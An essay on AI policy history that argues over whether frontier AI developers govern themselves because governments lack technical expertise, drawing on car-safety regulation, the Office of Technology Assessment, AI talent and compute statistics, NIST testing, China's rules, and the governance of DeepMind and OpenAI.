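# Why AI developers came to govern their own technology, and what governments could not do

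## What regulators need to know, and what happens when they do not know it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train such models. These frontier developers mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test for, whether a model is fit to release and when to stop. A public agency would have a large say in those decisions for a new drug or airliner. Self-governance means that the developers of a technology make and apply its rules themselves, with or without outside supervision.

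A common explanation for self-governance in AI is that governments lacked the people to regulate it. This is plausible, and people in the field were saying it by 2020. But it is also convenient for the companies, so it should be checked against what happened between 2014 and December 2026, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, where most of the companies and the first public testing bodies are. The first step is to establish what a regulator's work consists of.

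### What the job takes

A safety regulator sets a standard, inspects firms, tests products and punishes firms that fall short. Setting a standard mostly requires expert staff who know which failures matter and how to measure them. Inspection requires access to the product and the firm's records, though inspectors gain little from records they cannot interpret. Testing requires equipment, and punishment requires legal authority. Staff, access and equipment together make up state technical capacity, a government's ability to understand and test a technology itself. Legal authority is separate from this capacity, because a government can have a lot of authority and very little capacity, or the reverse.

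American safety standards set a minimum level of performance for cars, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet it, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, restated in a notice on its test procedures (NHTSA 2020). NHTSA staff then run random compliance tests, following step-by-step laboratory instructions. In a separate programme, they crash cars and publish star ratings. For model year 2025, NHTSA chose 37 vehicles for frontal, side and rollover tests, which together with earlier results gave ratings for about 87 percent of the new fleet. The system is not pure self-governance, because government engineers can run the same car into a wall and know what a bad result looks like.

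AI testing looks limited by comparison, and an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, makes that comparison directly. The US testing centre, a Commerce Department unit, began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

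Access is part of the difference, as well as money. Anybody can buy a car, but before release a frontier model sits on its developer's computers, so an outside tester needs the developer's permission or a law that compels access. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) say such testers need enough experience with the newest models to draw out their hidden abilities, deep enough access to imitate a real user, adequate resources, and time. They warn that a hurried test can be worse than none if it gives false assurance.

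A test result for a model also goes out of date faster than one for a car. Users discovered, for instance, that telling a language model to reason step by step made it better at some problems, and developers can retrain a released model on new data or connect it to new tools. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so even a well-funded government would have had to develop one.

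### A regulator that did not know

The car agency's history shows how much harm a lack of understanding can do. Starting in February 2014, General Motors recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The defect has been linked to more than 110 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2015) found that the agency had held data on the defect since 2003.

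In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had a report from a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt and named the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Two agency employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the link. Officials later told auditors that they had been unsure at the time when the air bags were supposed to deploy. Three of the people who screened air-bag complaints had no training in air bags, and one of them had transferred from work on child seats with no engineering or automotive background. A single employee first read about 330 consumer complaints a day, usually spending only seconds on each, and set roughly 90 percent of them aside.

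The agency had the legal power to inspect manufacturers' records but, according to its own officials, had never used it. The director of the defects office said it relied on an "honor system", although staff knew that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in reports to avoid the word "fire".

Ignorance explains only part of this, though someone who does not know when an air bag should open will struggle to notice that one has failed. GM also filed similar faults under different codes, and supervision inside the agency was poor. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew.

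A second episode, also relevant to AI, went better. In 2009 and 2010 many Toyota drivers complained that their cars sped up on their own, and people suspected the electronic throttle. The agency could not answer the questions convincingly, so it called in engineers from NASA. They searched the throttle software for faulty paths, tested cars for electromagnetic interference and identified two failures that could in theory cause the problem. One required two sensor faults at once, both undetected. The engineers reasoned that if this were happening, single faults that left an error code should turn up far more often in repair records. The records showed no such pattern, so the engineers judged the explanation implausible.

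*The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 report by a Transportation Research Board expert committee, agreed with the agency's decision to close the case but found it "troubling" that the agency had needed so much help with a system that was simple and mature by the standards of car electronics. The report said that one agency could not realistically employ every kind of specialist, and it recommended a standing panel of outside advisers. Expertise that one government office lacks may exist in another, as it did here at NASA. For AI, it is unclear which public body could have filled that role.

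### From self-governance to direct regulation

Governments can make up for what they do not know in several ways, most of which involve giving some of the work to industry. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, sort regulation into four methods. Prescriptive rules dictate technology or behaviour in detail. Licensing requires permission in advance. Performance-based rules, like the car standards, set a required result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow it, and penalises the firm if it does not.

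These methods describe the rule. Arrangements also differ in who does the checking, from people inside the company to people in the government.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who does the checking | What officials must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-governance | The company | The company | Nothing |
| Management-based regulation | The company, because a law requires a plan | Mostly the company; sometimes an outside certifier or the government | See that a plan exists and that the company follows it |
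| Delegated oversight | The government | Company employees whom the regulator has authorised | Recognise bad work by those employees |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | An industry body, such as FINRA in American finance | The industry body | Supervise the body |
| Direct regulation | The government | The government | All of the regulator's work |

Management-based regulation comes close to direct regulation if officials must approve a company's plan and are competent to judge it. If nobody in government can tell a good plan from a bad one, the company still writes its own rules, and the law only requires it to follow them. Clark and Hadfield note that management-based regulation is also called "enforced self-regulation". This matters for AI because many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards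 each one triggers. A law can make such a document compulsory even if nobody in government is able to judge it.

Delegation has a similar weakness. It saves a regulator labour, but the regulator still has to understand the work well enough to catch mistakes. Clark and Hadfield cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. It crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing manage the employees who carried out checks on the regulator's behalf.

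### The argument before the institutions existed

When Clark and Hadfield published their paper, Clark worked at OpenAI and Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, also held a position at OpenAI, so their own colleagues might fill the gap they described. One of their examples is the European "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove irrelevant or outdated results. The search engines themselves judge the requests, and Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were handling close to 600 a day. Clark and Hadfield attribute this reliance on companies to governments' limited technical and financial resources, and they expected AI to make it worse. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, compared with a total of about $6 billion for the US National Science Foundation. Clark and Hadfield add that the people who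 design public regulation mostly come from the humanities and social sciences, with few engineers among them.

They propose a market in regulation rather than self-regulation, which in their view lacks political accountability and leaves most of the power with firms that have a conflict of interest. To address tampering with the inputs to the AI software in commercial drones, for example, the government would set an outcome, such as a limit on how often such attacks succeed. It would license several independent private regulators, and every drone company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and one that failed to deliver the outcome could lose its licence.

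The scheme reduces what a government has to know, but officials would still have to measure the outcomes and notice when a private regulator was being lenient with its customers. Clark and Hadfield accept this, and discuss the example of credit rating agencies. American financial rules relied for decades on the judgements of these private firms, which had almost no oversight and gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Clark and Hadfield also concede that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were building a given kind of AI. That looks like a serious objection for frontier models, which only a handful of developers build.

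Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, shared the diagnosis in 2023 but gave the state a larger role. They start from three features of frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread. In early 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites within a week of its announcement. The group wants oversight to begin during development, because rules that apply only when a model is used would come too late. This oversight would need safety standards, a way for officials to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply, possibly by licensing the riskiest models.

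The plan includes self-regulation as a first step, because company practices can grow into public standards. It describes this step as unlikely to be enough, since a voluntary scheme has no one to find and punish developers that ignore it. According to the plan, a regulator with too little expertise depends on the industry for information, which weakens enforcement and raises the risk of capture, where an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. The plan also describes a risk that rules written too early would lock in a poor understanding of the technology. To address both problems, it calls for investing soon in experts and tests, treating a state's lack of expertise as a reason to hire.

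Dean Ball, a policy writer, doubts that hiring would solve the problem. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, and that governments should generally avoid pursuing goals they cannot define. He also defends government slowness, because a body that can imprison people should not be free to rewrite its rules from week to week, whereas private institutions can experiment. He wants those institutions to include more than the industry, and to work under transparency rules and government oversight.

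If he is right, even a well-staffed agency would have struggled. However, his argument treats two kinds of ignorance as one. Developers may not have known how to prove a model safe, but their access let them experiment on it months before anyone outside could.

### Could not, or did not

The claim that a shortage of public expertise led to self-governance has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, companies governed AI because the state could not. In the weak version, the state's lack of expertise gave companies the opportunity, but they had their own reasons for taking it. Clark and Hadfield give one such reason when they say that many self-regulatory efforts exist to ward off government regulation.

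The two forms predict different behaviour only once public expertise grows. The strong form predicts that companies will then hand tasks over to a competent public body. Clark and Hadfield sketched such a handover for drones, in which an industry consortium would stand in for the regulator at first and commit to a plan for passing oversight to a public agency once the approach had proved itself. The weak form predicts that companies will keep the tasks, or give up the laborious ones and keep the decisions. A developer that lets a public institute test a model gives up some time and secrecy, but it would have to let the institute block a release to show that it was giving up control.

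Company support for public testers is also hard to interpret. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the US testing centre, according to ABC News. The request would make sense for a company that wants to be relieved of a job it never sought, and equally for one that would welcome a capable tester with no power to stop anything.

If developers wrote their rules before any government had tried to oversee them, or fought laws that would have given public experts something to enforce, then governments' lack of expert staff explains less of why developers govern themselves. If the strong form of the staffing explanation is right, developers should keep less of the work to themselves in Britain, which has a much larger testing budget. Firms in older industries that policed themselves under a regulator with plenty of experts must have had some other motive.

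The most difficult complication is that a government can choose to be short of expertise. An administration that prefers to let developers police themselves has little reason to pay for testers, and its shortage of staff is then partly a result of self-governance. The strong form of the claim that developers came to govern AI because governments lacked expertise holds only if some governments wanted to do this work, tried, and failed for lack of people who understood it.

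## How public expertise in AI fell behind

American legislators complained about relying on outside experts long before they worried about AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often took advice on a research programme from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. Congress created its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972, began funding it in fiscal year 1974 and withdrew the money in 1995. People who think Washington understands too little about technology often begin their account with the OTA's loss of funding.

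### Congress closes its technology office

OTA's job was to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). A committee chair asked for a study, OTA's staff brought in outside specialists, and the report set out options without recommending one. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. In two decades the office produced about 750 reports and papers. It was always small. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about $33 million in 2019 prices, and Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors.

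Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and cut OTA as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said other congressional agencies could do the same work, though he conceded that OTA "has done a good job". Critics had also complained for years that its reports came too late to be useful, since a full study could take 18 months or more. OTA had also created a political grudge in the 1980s by doubting that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of putting the goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis.

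Some Republicans tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). One plan would have cut its budget by about a third and moved the remaining analysts into the Congressional Research Service, but it failed. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but Congress left the money out of the final spending act.

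OTA advised legislators and regulated nobody, and the law that created it prohibited it from running laboratories or test facilities. Had it survived, it could have explained language models to Congress but not tested them. Its closure matters more for what it suggests about Congress's motives than for its practical effect. Members gave up a source of expertise that many of them admitted was good, partly to save a small sum and partly because some of them disliked its conclusions.

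Congress also rebuilt much of the in-house expertise it had lost in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science team in 2019. The team started with 49 people and expected to have 175 in 2025, 42 of them with PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That is more staff than the cap ever allowed OTA, though they cover everything from microbiology to aerospace and only some work on AI. The team had published 32 technology assessments since 2019, including two on generative AI in 2024, and could answer a member's question in as little as a day, which addressed the old complaint about speed.

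### Where the researchers went

The number of trained people measures the gap better than the fate of one office does. *The 2023 AI Index Report*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that in 2011 companies hired 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada and universities hired 41.6 percent. By 2024, according to the institute's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies hired 62.75 percent, universities 31.59 percent and government just under 2 percent. Both reports draw on the Taulbee Survey, in which computer science departments report what their new PhDs did next.

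These percentages include graduates who became self-employed, found no job or did something else. Among those who went to one of the three main sectors, industry's share peaked at 77 percent in 2022 and fell to 65 percent in 2024. Over the same two years, universities increased their hiring of new AI PhDs from 79 to 145, taking 66 of the 80 extra graduates. They hired about twice as many in 2024 as in 2010, when they took 72, but their share shrank over that period because companies increased their hiring much faster.

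Few new AI PhDs went into government, even before the commercial boom. Subtracting the other two sectors from the yearly totals leaves about six for government in 2010 and between two and nine in every year through 2024. Over the whole period, government took 77 and companies took 2,263. These figures do not fit very well with the familiar account of companies luring experts away from the state. Companies took a growing share of the people whom officials might otherwise have consulted in universities, as the car-safety agency consulted NASA's engineers about Toyota.

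The survey is a limited measure of expertise. It records only first jobs, so it misses a professor who leaves for Google at 45, and it leaves out the many good engineers without doctorates. Still, only an enormous undercount would change the conclusion about government.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, describes a tight market for AI workers. Job advertisements asking for AI software skills grew by 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, while the number of PhDs in relevant software fields grew by 2.9 percent a year. The council warns that advertisements and degrees are too different to compare directly, and its list of relevant fields is broad, including mathematics and several kinds of engineering. Still, an employer that hired slowly or paid badly would have struggled in that market.

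A testing body needs dozens of specialists, and the country was producing hundreds a year. Government attracted nine of the 2024 graduates in the Taulbee figures, but would have gained about 44 if it had attracted one in ten.

### Pay, delay and citizenship

Most professional federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which the law capped at $191,900 in 2024. The cap had been a problem for AI recruitment well before then. In 2016, when it was $160,300, OpenAI, then still a non-profit, paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, about twelve times as much. AI professionals' salaries kept rising, by 10 to 13 percent between 2021 and 2022, according to a survey cited by the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council puts labour at 29 to 49 percent of the total costs of companies training frontier models.

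Federal hiring was also slow, so candidates with an offer from a company had little reason to wait. The average appointment took 101 days in fiscal 2023, against an official target of 80, and a post that needs a security clearance can take months longer.

Citizenship is a less familiar obstacle than pay. Whatever salary they offer, federal agencies can normally appoint only American citizens and nationals to the regular civil service. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related PhDs that American universities awarded in 2022, by the economists' broad definition, and have earned more than half every year since 2003.

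All three obstacles are real, but they are rules that the government made and can change. Congress has let several financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, pay above the General Schedule. Agencies can borrow professors who stay on their university's payroll. Pay cannot be the whole explanation, because universities also pay much less than AI companies and still attracted 145 new AI PhDs in 2024. Universities let researchers publish freely and choose their own problems. For most of this period, federal agencies had no frontier model to study and no office assigned to study one, so it is hard to see what an ambitious researcher would have gone there to do.

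### Models, machines and money

People gain expertise in AI partly by building large systems and watching them go wrong, which is one reason it matters who builds them. Several groups have tried to measure who does. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looks at the models that took the most computing power to train. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts the supercomputers.

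| Study | What it counted | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Models that Epoch AI selected by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates | Industry made 87 of 95 in 2025 (91.6%); universities working alone made one |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The top quarter by computing power among models of the same period, from a set of 650 | Universities' share fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s; industry-only teams made about 81% in 2022 |
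| Pilz and colleagues | Computing power of 470 AI supercomputers, sorted by owner | Companies' share rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025; the public share fell from about 60% to about 15% |

None of these counts is complete. A list of notable models could favour companies, because a company can make a model notable by releasing it to millions of users. To address this, Besiroglu and colleagues dropped models that had qualified only through wide use, and industry still dominated. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private, and the true shift may be larger than measured.

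The pattern is strongest for large language and image models. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, and credited 16 to companies alone and one to universities alone. The largest self-supervised model they found from a university-led team, a model of proteins, used less than 1 percent of the computing power behind industry's largest model. Yet that team had used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. Lack of money was one cause. Another was that running thousands of chips together takes dedicated engineers, which PhD students and small research groups don't have.

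Public funding for AI research was small compared with company spending. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and that Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. The comparison slightly overstates Google's relative spending, because the public figure covers only universities and leaves out military research, while a company laboratory's spending includes salaries and all overheads.

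Chesterman and Loy worry mostly about universities, which lose the ability to check results when the leading systems are private. A regulator that hopes to rely on academic advice has the same problem. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Besiroglu and colleagues found that papers written entirely by company researchers were about 32 percentage points less likely to come with code than papers written entirely by academics. That estimate is based on 94 papers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is expected.

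The US government apparently still owned the world's most powerful AI supercomputer after companies had pulled far ahead in language models. In June 2019 the most powerful one that Pilz and colleagues could find was Summit, at Oak Ridge. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, it was Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, with about $600 million of hardware. The government had bought both machines for science in general, and nobody had told the laboratory to build or examine chatbots. Companies took the lead in hardware only afterwards, with a Meta system in 2024 and then xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware by March 2025.

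Evaluating a model also takes much less computing power than training it. A government does not need a Colossus to test a frontier model, so the figures on machines better explain why governments and universities stopped building leading models than why governments did not inspect them. The figures do show where people were learning to train large models. An engineer who has done this for two years has a sense of how the models fail that is hard to gain from outside, and after about 2020 almost all the places to gain it were companies.

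### A hiring drive and its reversal

The US government eventually tried to recruit AI specialists. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a government-wide hiring drive with quicker procedures for them. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. The Department of Homeland Security set out to hire 50 for an "AI Corps".

The government's hiring drive brought in two hundred people in nine months, far more than the nine new PhDs a year, which is evidence that it could hire. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the drive recruited experienced technologists and product managers as well as researchers. It also placed them across agencies that mostly wanted help using AI in their own work, such as processing claims or finding fraud. Someone who can install a fraud detector at a benefits agency can't necessarily judge whether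 a frontier model could help make a weapon. Only a small part of the drive addressed that problem, mainly through the new US testing centre.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees. New federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, so those who had joined during the hiring drive were easier to dismiss than longer-serving colleagues.

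The IRS is an example of what the cuts could do to a technical team. Early in 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to a GAO audit that The Washington Times (2026) reported. Its chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left, and the office that handles contracts for AI tools lost 40 percent of its staff. The auditors warned of a skills gap that "could be hard to close". Although these employees ran AI for the tax agency and did not supervise AI companies, they were among the staff a government would draw on to begin that supervision.

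Congress also came close to undoing its own effort to rebuild expertise. In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by roughly half, to $415.4 million (*Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). According to MeriTalk, GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, replied that he would have to dismiss at least 2,200 people, 63 percent of the staff, and that the cut would reverse Congress's instruction to build up scientific expertise. The cut did not go through. GAO later requested $860 million, which FedScoop describes as 5.9 percent more than in fiscal 2026. That implies a 2026 budget of about $812 million, almost the same as in 2025. GAO's workforce still shrank, and even $860 million would pay for 10.2 percent fewer posts than it had at the end of fiscal 2024.

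Companies were already deciding for themselves what to test and release when these losses began, so the losses cannot explain how self-governance started, though they may help explain why it lasted. They also make it harder to treat a lack of expertise as something that just happened to the government, since it had employed the people who left in 2025 and the decision to let them go was political.

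### Where the government did have experts

The American state understood at least one kind of AI well enough to test it, so a general inability to understand AI cannot explain its failure with other kinds. For more than two decades the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, has tested the face recognition software that companies sell. The Biden administration later set up the US testing centre within NIST.

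A developer that wants its face recognition program tested sends NIST a version that runs without revealing the source code. NIST's staff run it on their own computers, using government photographs the developer has never seen, including police mugshots and visa pictures, and publish the error rates under the developer's name. In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 programs from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many programs were more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The gap varied a great deal between developers and was very small in some of the most accurate programs, differences that a customer could not have learned about from the developers' own advertising.

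Face recognition is easier to test than a chatbot because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The government already owned millions of suitable pictures, and the software was small enough for a developer to hand over. Federal agencies were also large customers, which gave developers a reason to take part. NIST's success shows that a federal agency could recruit and keep people who were excellent at measuring one kind of AI, though NIST has had its own performance-based pay system instead of the General Schedule since the late 1980s. That success does not prove that NIST could have tested frontier models equally well in 2020, because most of the questions that matter about a general-purpose model have no single right answer, and the developer usually keeps the model on its own machines.

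NIST could test face recognition programs, but it had no power to keep a bad one off the market, and taking part was voluntary. Amazon, which sold face recognition to police, did not submit its software for the 2019 study. Congress had the results but passed no general law on face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until there was a federal law. The companies set these limits themselves even though the government had some of the best testers in the world, which suggests that expertise was not the main thing missing.

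The defence and intelligence agencies had a different kind of expertise. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded AI research since the 1960s, and the National Security Agency opened an AI security centre in 2023. The government's nuclear weapons laboratories know which details would really help someone build a bomb. Much of that knowledge is secret by law, so AI companies lack the expertise to test their models for nuclear dangers without the government's help.

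But military money did not make the state self-sufficient. When the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, which used software to identify objects in drone footage, it turned to Google, among others. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested. The Taulbee figures support this, because the government category never exceeded nine new PhDs a year and presumably includes defence and intelligence agencies. However, contractors and university laboratories do a good deal of military research, and the survey would not count their staff as government employees.

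These agencies tested systems they meant to buy and studied those of foreign rivals, but overseeing commercial products was not their job. Their staff could not easily share classified work with a civilian regulator, and no civilian regulator for general-purpose models existed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no federal agency was responsible for deciding whether such a model was safe to release. The American shortage of expertise looks much more specific than the usual account suggests. The government had a small number of AI experts in several places, but almost none of them worked on civilian oversight of general-purpose models, because almost no such posts existed.

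### China's state-backed laboratories

China is a useful comparison because its government put more public money into building large models. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese organisations trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry. They single out the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, for the funding and computing power it offered researchers. In 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, but no public laboratory in the United States was attempting anything comparable. In June 2021 a Chinese supercomputer, Sunway OceanLight, was also the leading machine in the data of Pilz and colleagues.

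The public laboratories later lost that position, and by 2025 most of the leading Chinese developers were companies. By Stanford HAI's count, Alibaba produced 11 of the year's notable models, more than any other organisation except OpenAI and Google. Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, had a part in four. Most of those four must have been joint projects, since only one of the year's 95 notable models came from universities working alone. State support apparently slowed the move to industry in China but did not prevent it, which suggests that cost and commercial demand drove the move more than anything peculiar to American government.

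Since August 2023, however, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The companies do much of the testing themselves. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check its model's answers against a list of risks, many of them political. Officials then review the results and test the model with their own questions.

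Chinese regulators' review of AI products is a narrower job than judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Much of it is censorship, and a regulator can recognise a forbidden opinion without knowing much about machine learning. Still, the Chinese arrangement separates technical work from control over release, which tend to go together in American discussions. Chinese developers do most of the technical work, much as American ones do, but the state decides whether the public gets the product. It could do this without first matching the companies' expertise because it had the legal authority and wanted to use it.

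## The first internal bodies and the GPT-2 release, 2014 to 2019

In January 2014, almost nine years before ChatGPT, Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board, which no government had asked for. Over the next five years, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google all created bodies or rules to restrain themselves, and in 2019 OpenAI alone decided when to release its language model GPT-2 to the public. Because no government had yet tried to supervise general-purpose AI, these actions are good evidence of what the founders were worried about at the start.

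### DeepMind and its owner

DeepMind's founders were worried about Google. In the year before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843* that 9to5Google summarised in 2019. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. If DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, the ethics board would have sole control of it.

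The board had a lot of power on paper, but outsiders could not tell whether it had ever overruled anyone. The public learned of it only through a leak, and DeepMind would not say who sat on it or whether it had met. The Guardian wrote in January 2017 that it had asked about the board repeatedly since the sale and received one answer on the record.

The founders then tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind's managers suggested a partial spin-out, or a legal form that non-profit groups use. Google had paid more than $500 million for the laboratory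 and was still covering its losses, and it ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021).

Google prevailed, and DeepMind has moved closer to it since. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and the man who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

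According to public accounts, the negotiators argued about how much control a parent company should have. A regulator with excellent engineers would not have settled that argument, but a law on who may control AGI might have.

### OpenAI's founders and the regulation letter

OpenAI's founders spoke in favour of government regulation. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, titled part of his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2* "The need for regulation". He generally thought technology had too many rules, but made an exception for machines more intelligent than people. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* quotes him as saying that the American government "and all other governments" should regulate their development. He attributed the lack of discussion about what to do to people not believing in the danger, the difficulty of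 the problem, and the fact that such machines were probably decades away.

He was also planning a laboratory. In May 2015 he described it in an email to Elon Musk, adding, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." The email is now public in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection drawn partly from Musk's later lawsuit. The next month he proposed five people to govern the laboratory, all of whom had made their names in the technology business: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the June email, as quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear.

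Altman had also been planning a public letter calling for regulation. In an email that The Decoder published, he told Musk that the right plan was to wait for the laboratory "to get going" and release the letter afterwards. The email is some of the best evidence of the founders' order of priorities because Altman was not writing for officials or the press. He was, however, courting a donor known to fear AI, so he had a reason to sound keen on rules. But if he had thought of the laboratory as a stopgap for a government that lacked experts, he would probably have said so in the pitch and been in more of a hurry to release the letter.

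OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs instead of the board of five. A non-profit has no shareholders to sue over lost profits, so its directors could in principle put safety ahead of income. Musk pledged $1 billion in donations, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter stating that its main duty was to humanity, and that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It also said it would publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. OpenAI's own board would judge whether a rival was careful enough or close enough, and no outsider could force OpenAI to keep its promise.

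OpenAI changed its structure to raise money before any of those clauses came into play. OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* that everyone had agreed in 2017 that the next phase needed a for-profit company, and that the talks with Musk failed because he wanted full control. That account comes from one side of a lawsuit. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay on power moving from states to companies, compares OpenAI's 2015 statement that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" with its statement just over three years later that it wanted "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent".

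### The power to dismiss a chief executive

After 2019 the non-profit's board still controlled the company. Investors had no vote, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive. This arrangement was supposed to hold the company to its mission when that conflicted with profit.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is instead a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both a stated public purpose and the shareholders' interests. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and their share of the board would grow over time to a majority. Shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but only by a very large majority.

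OpenAI's board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

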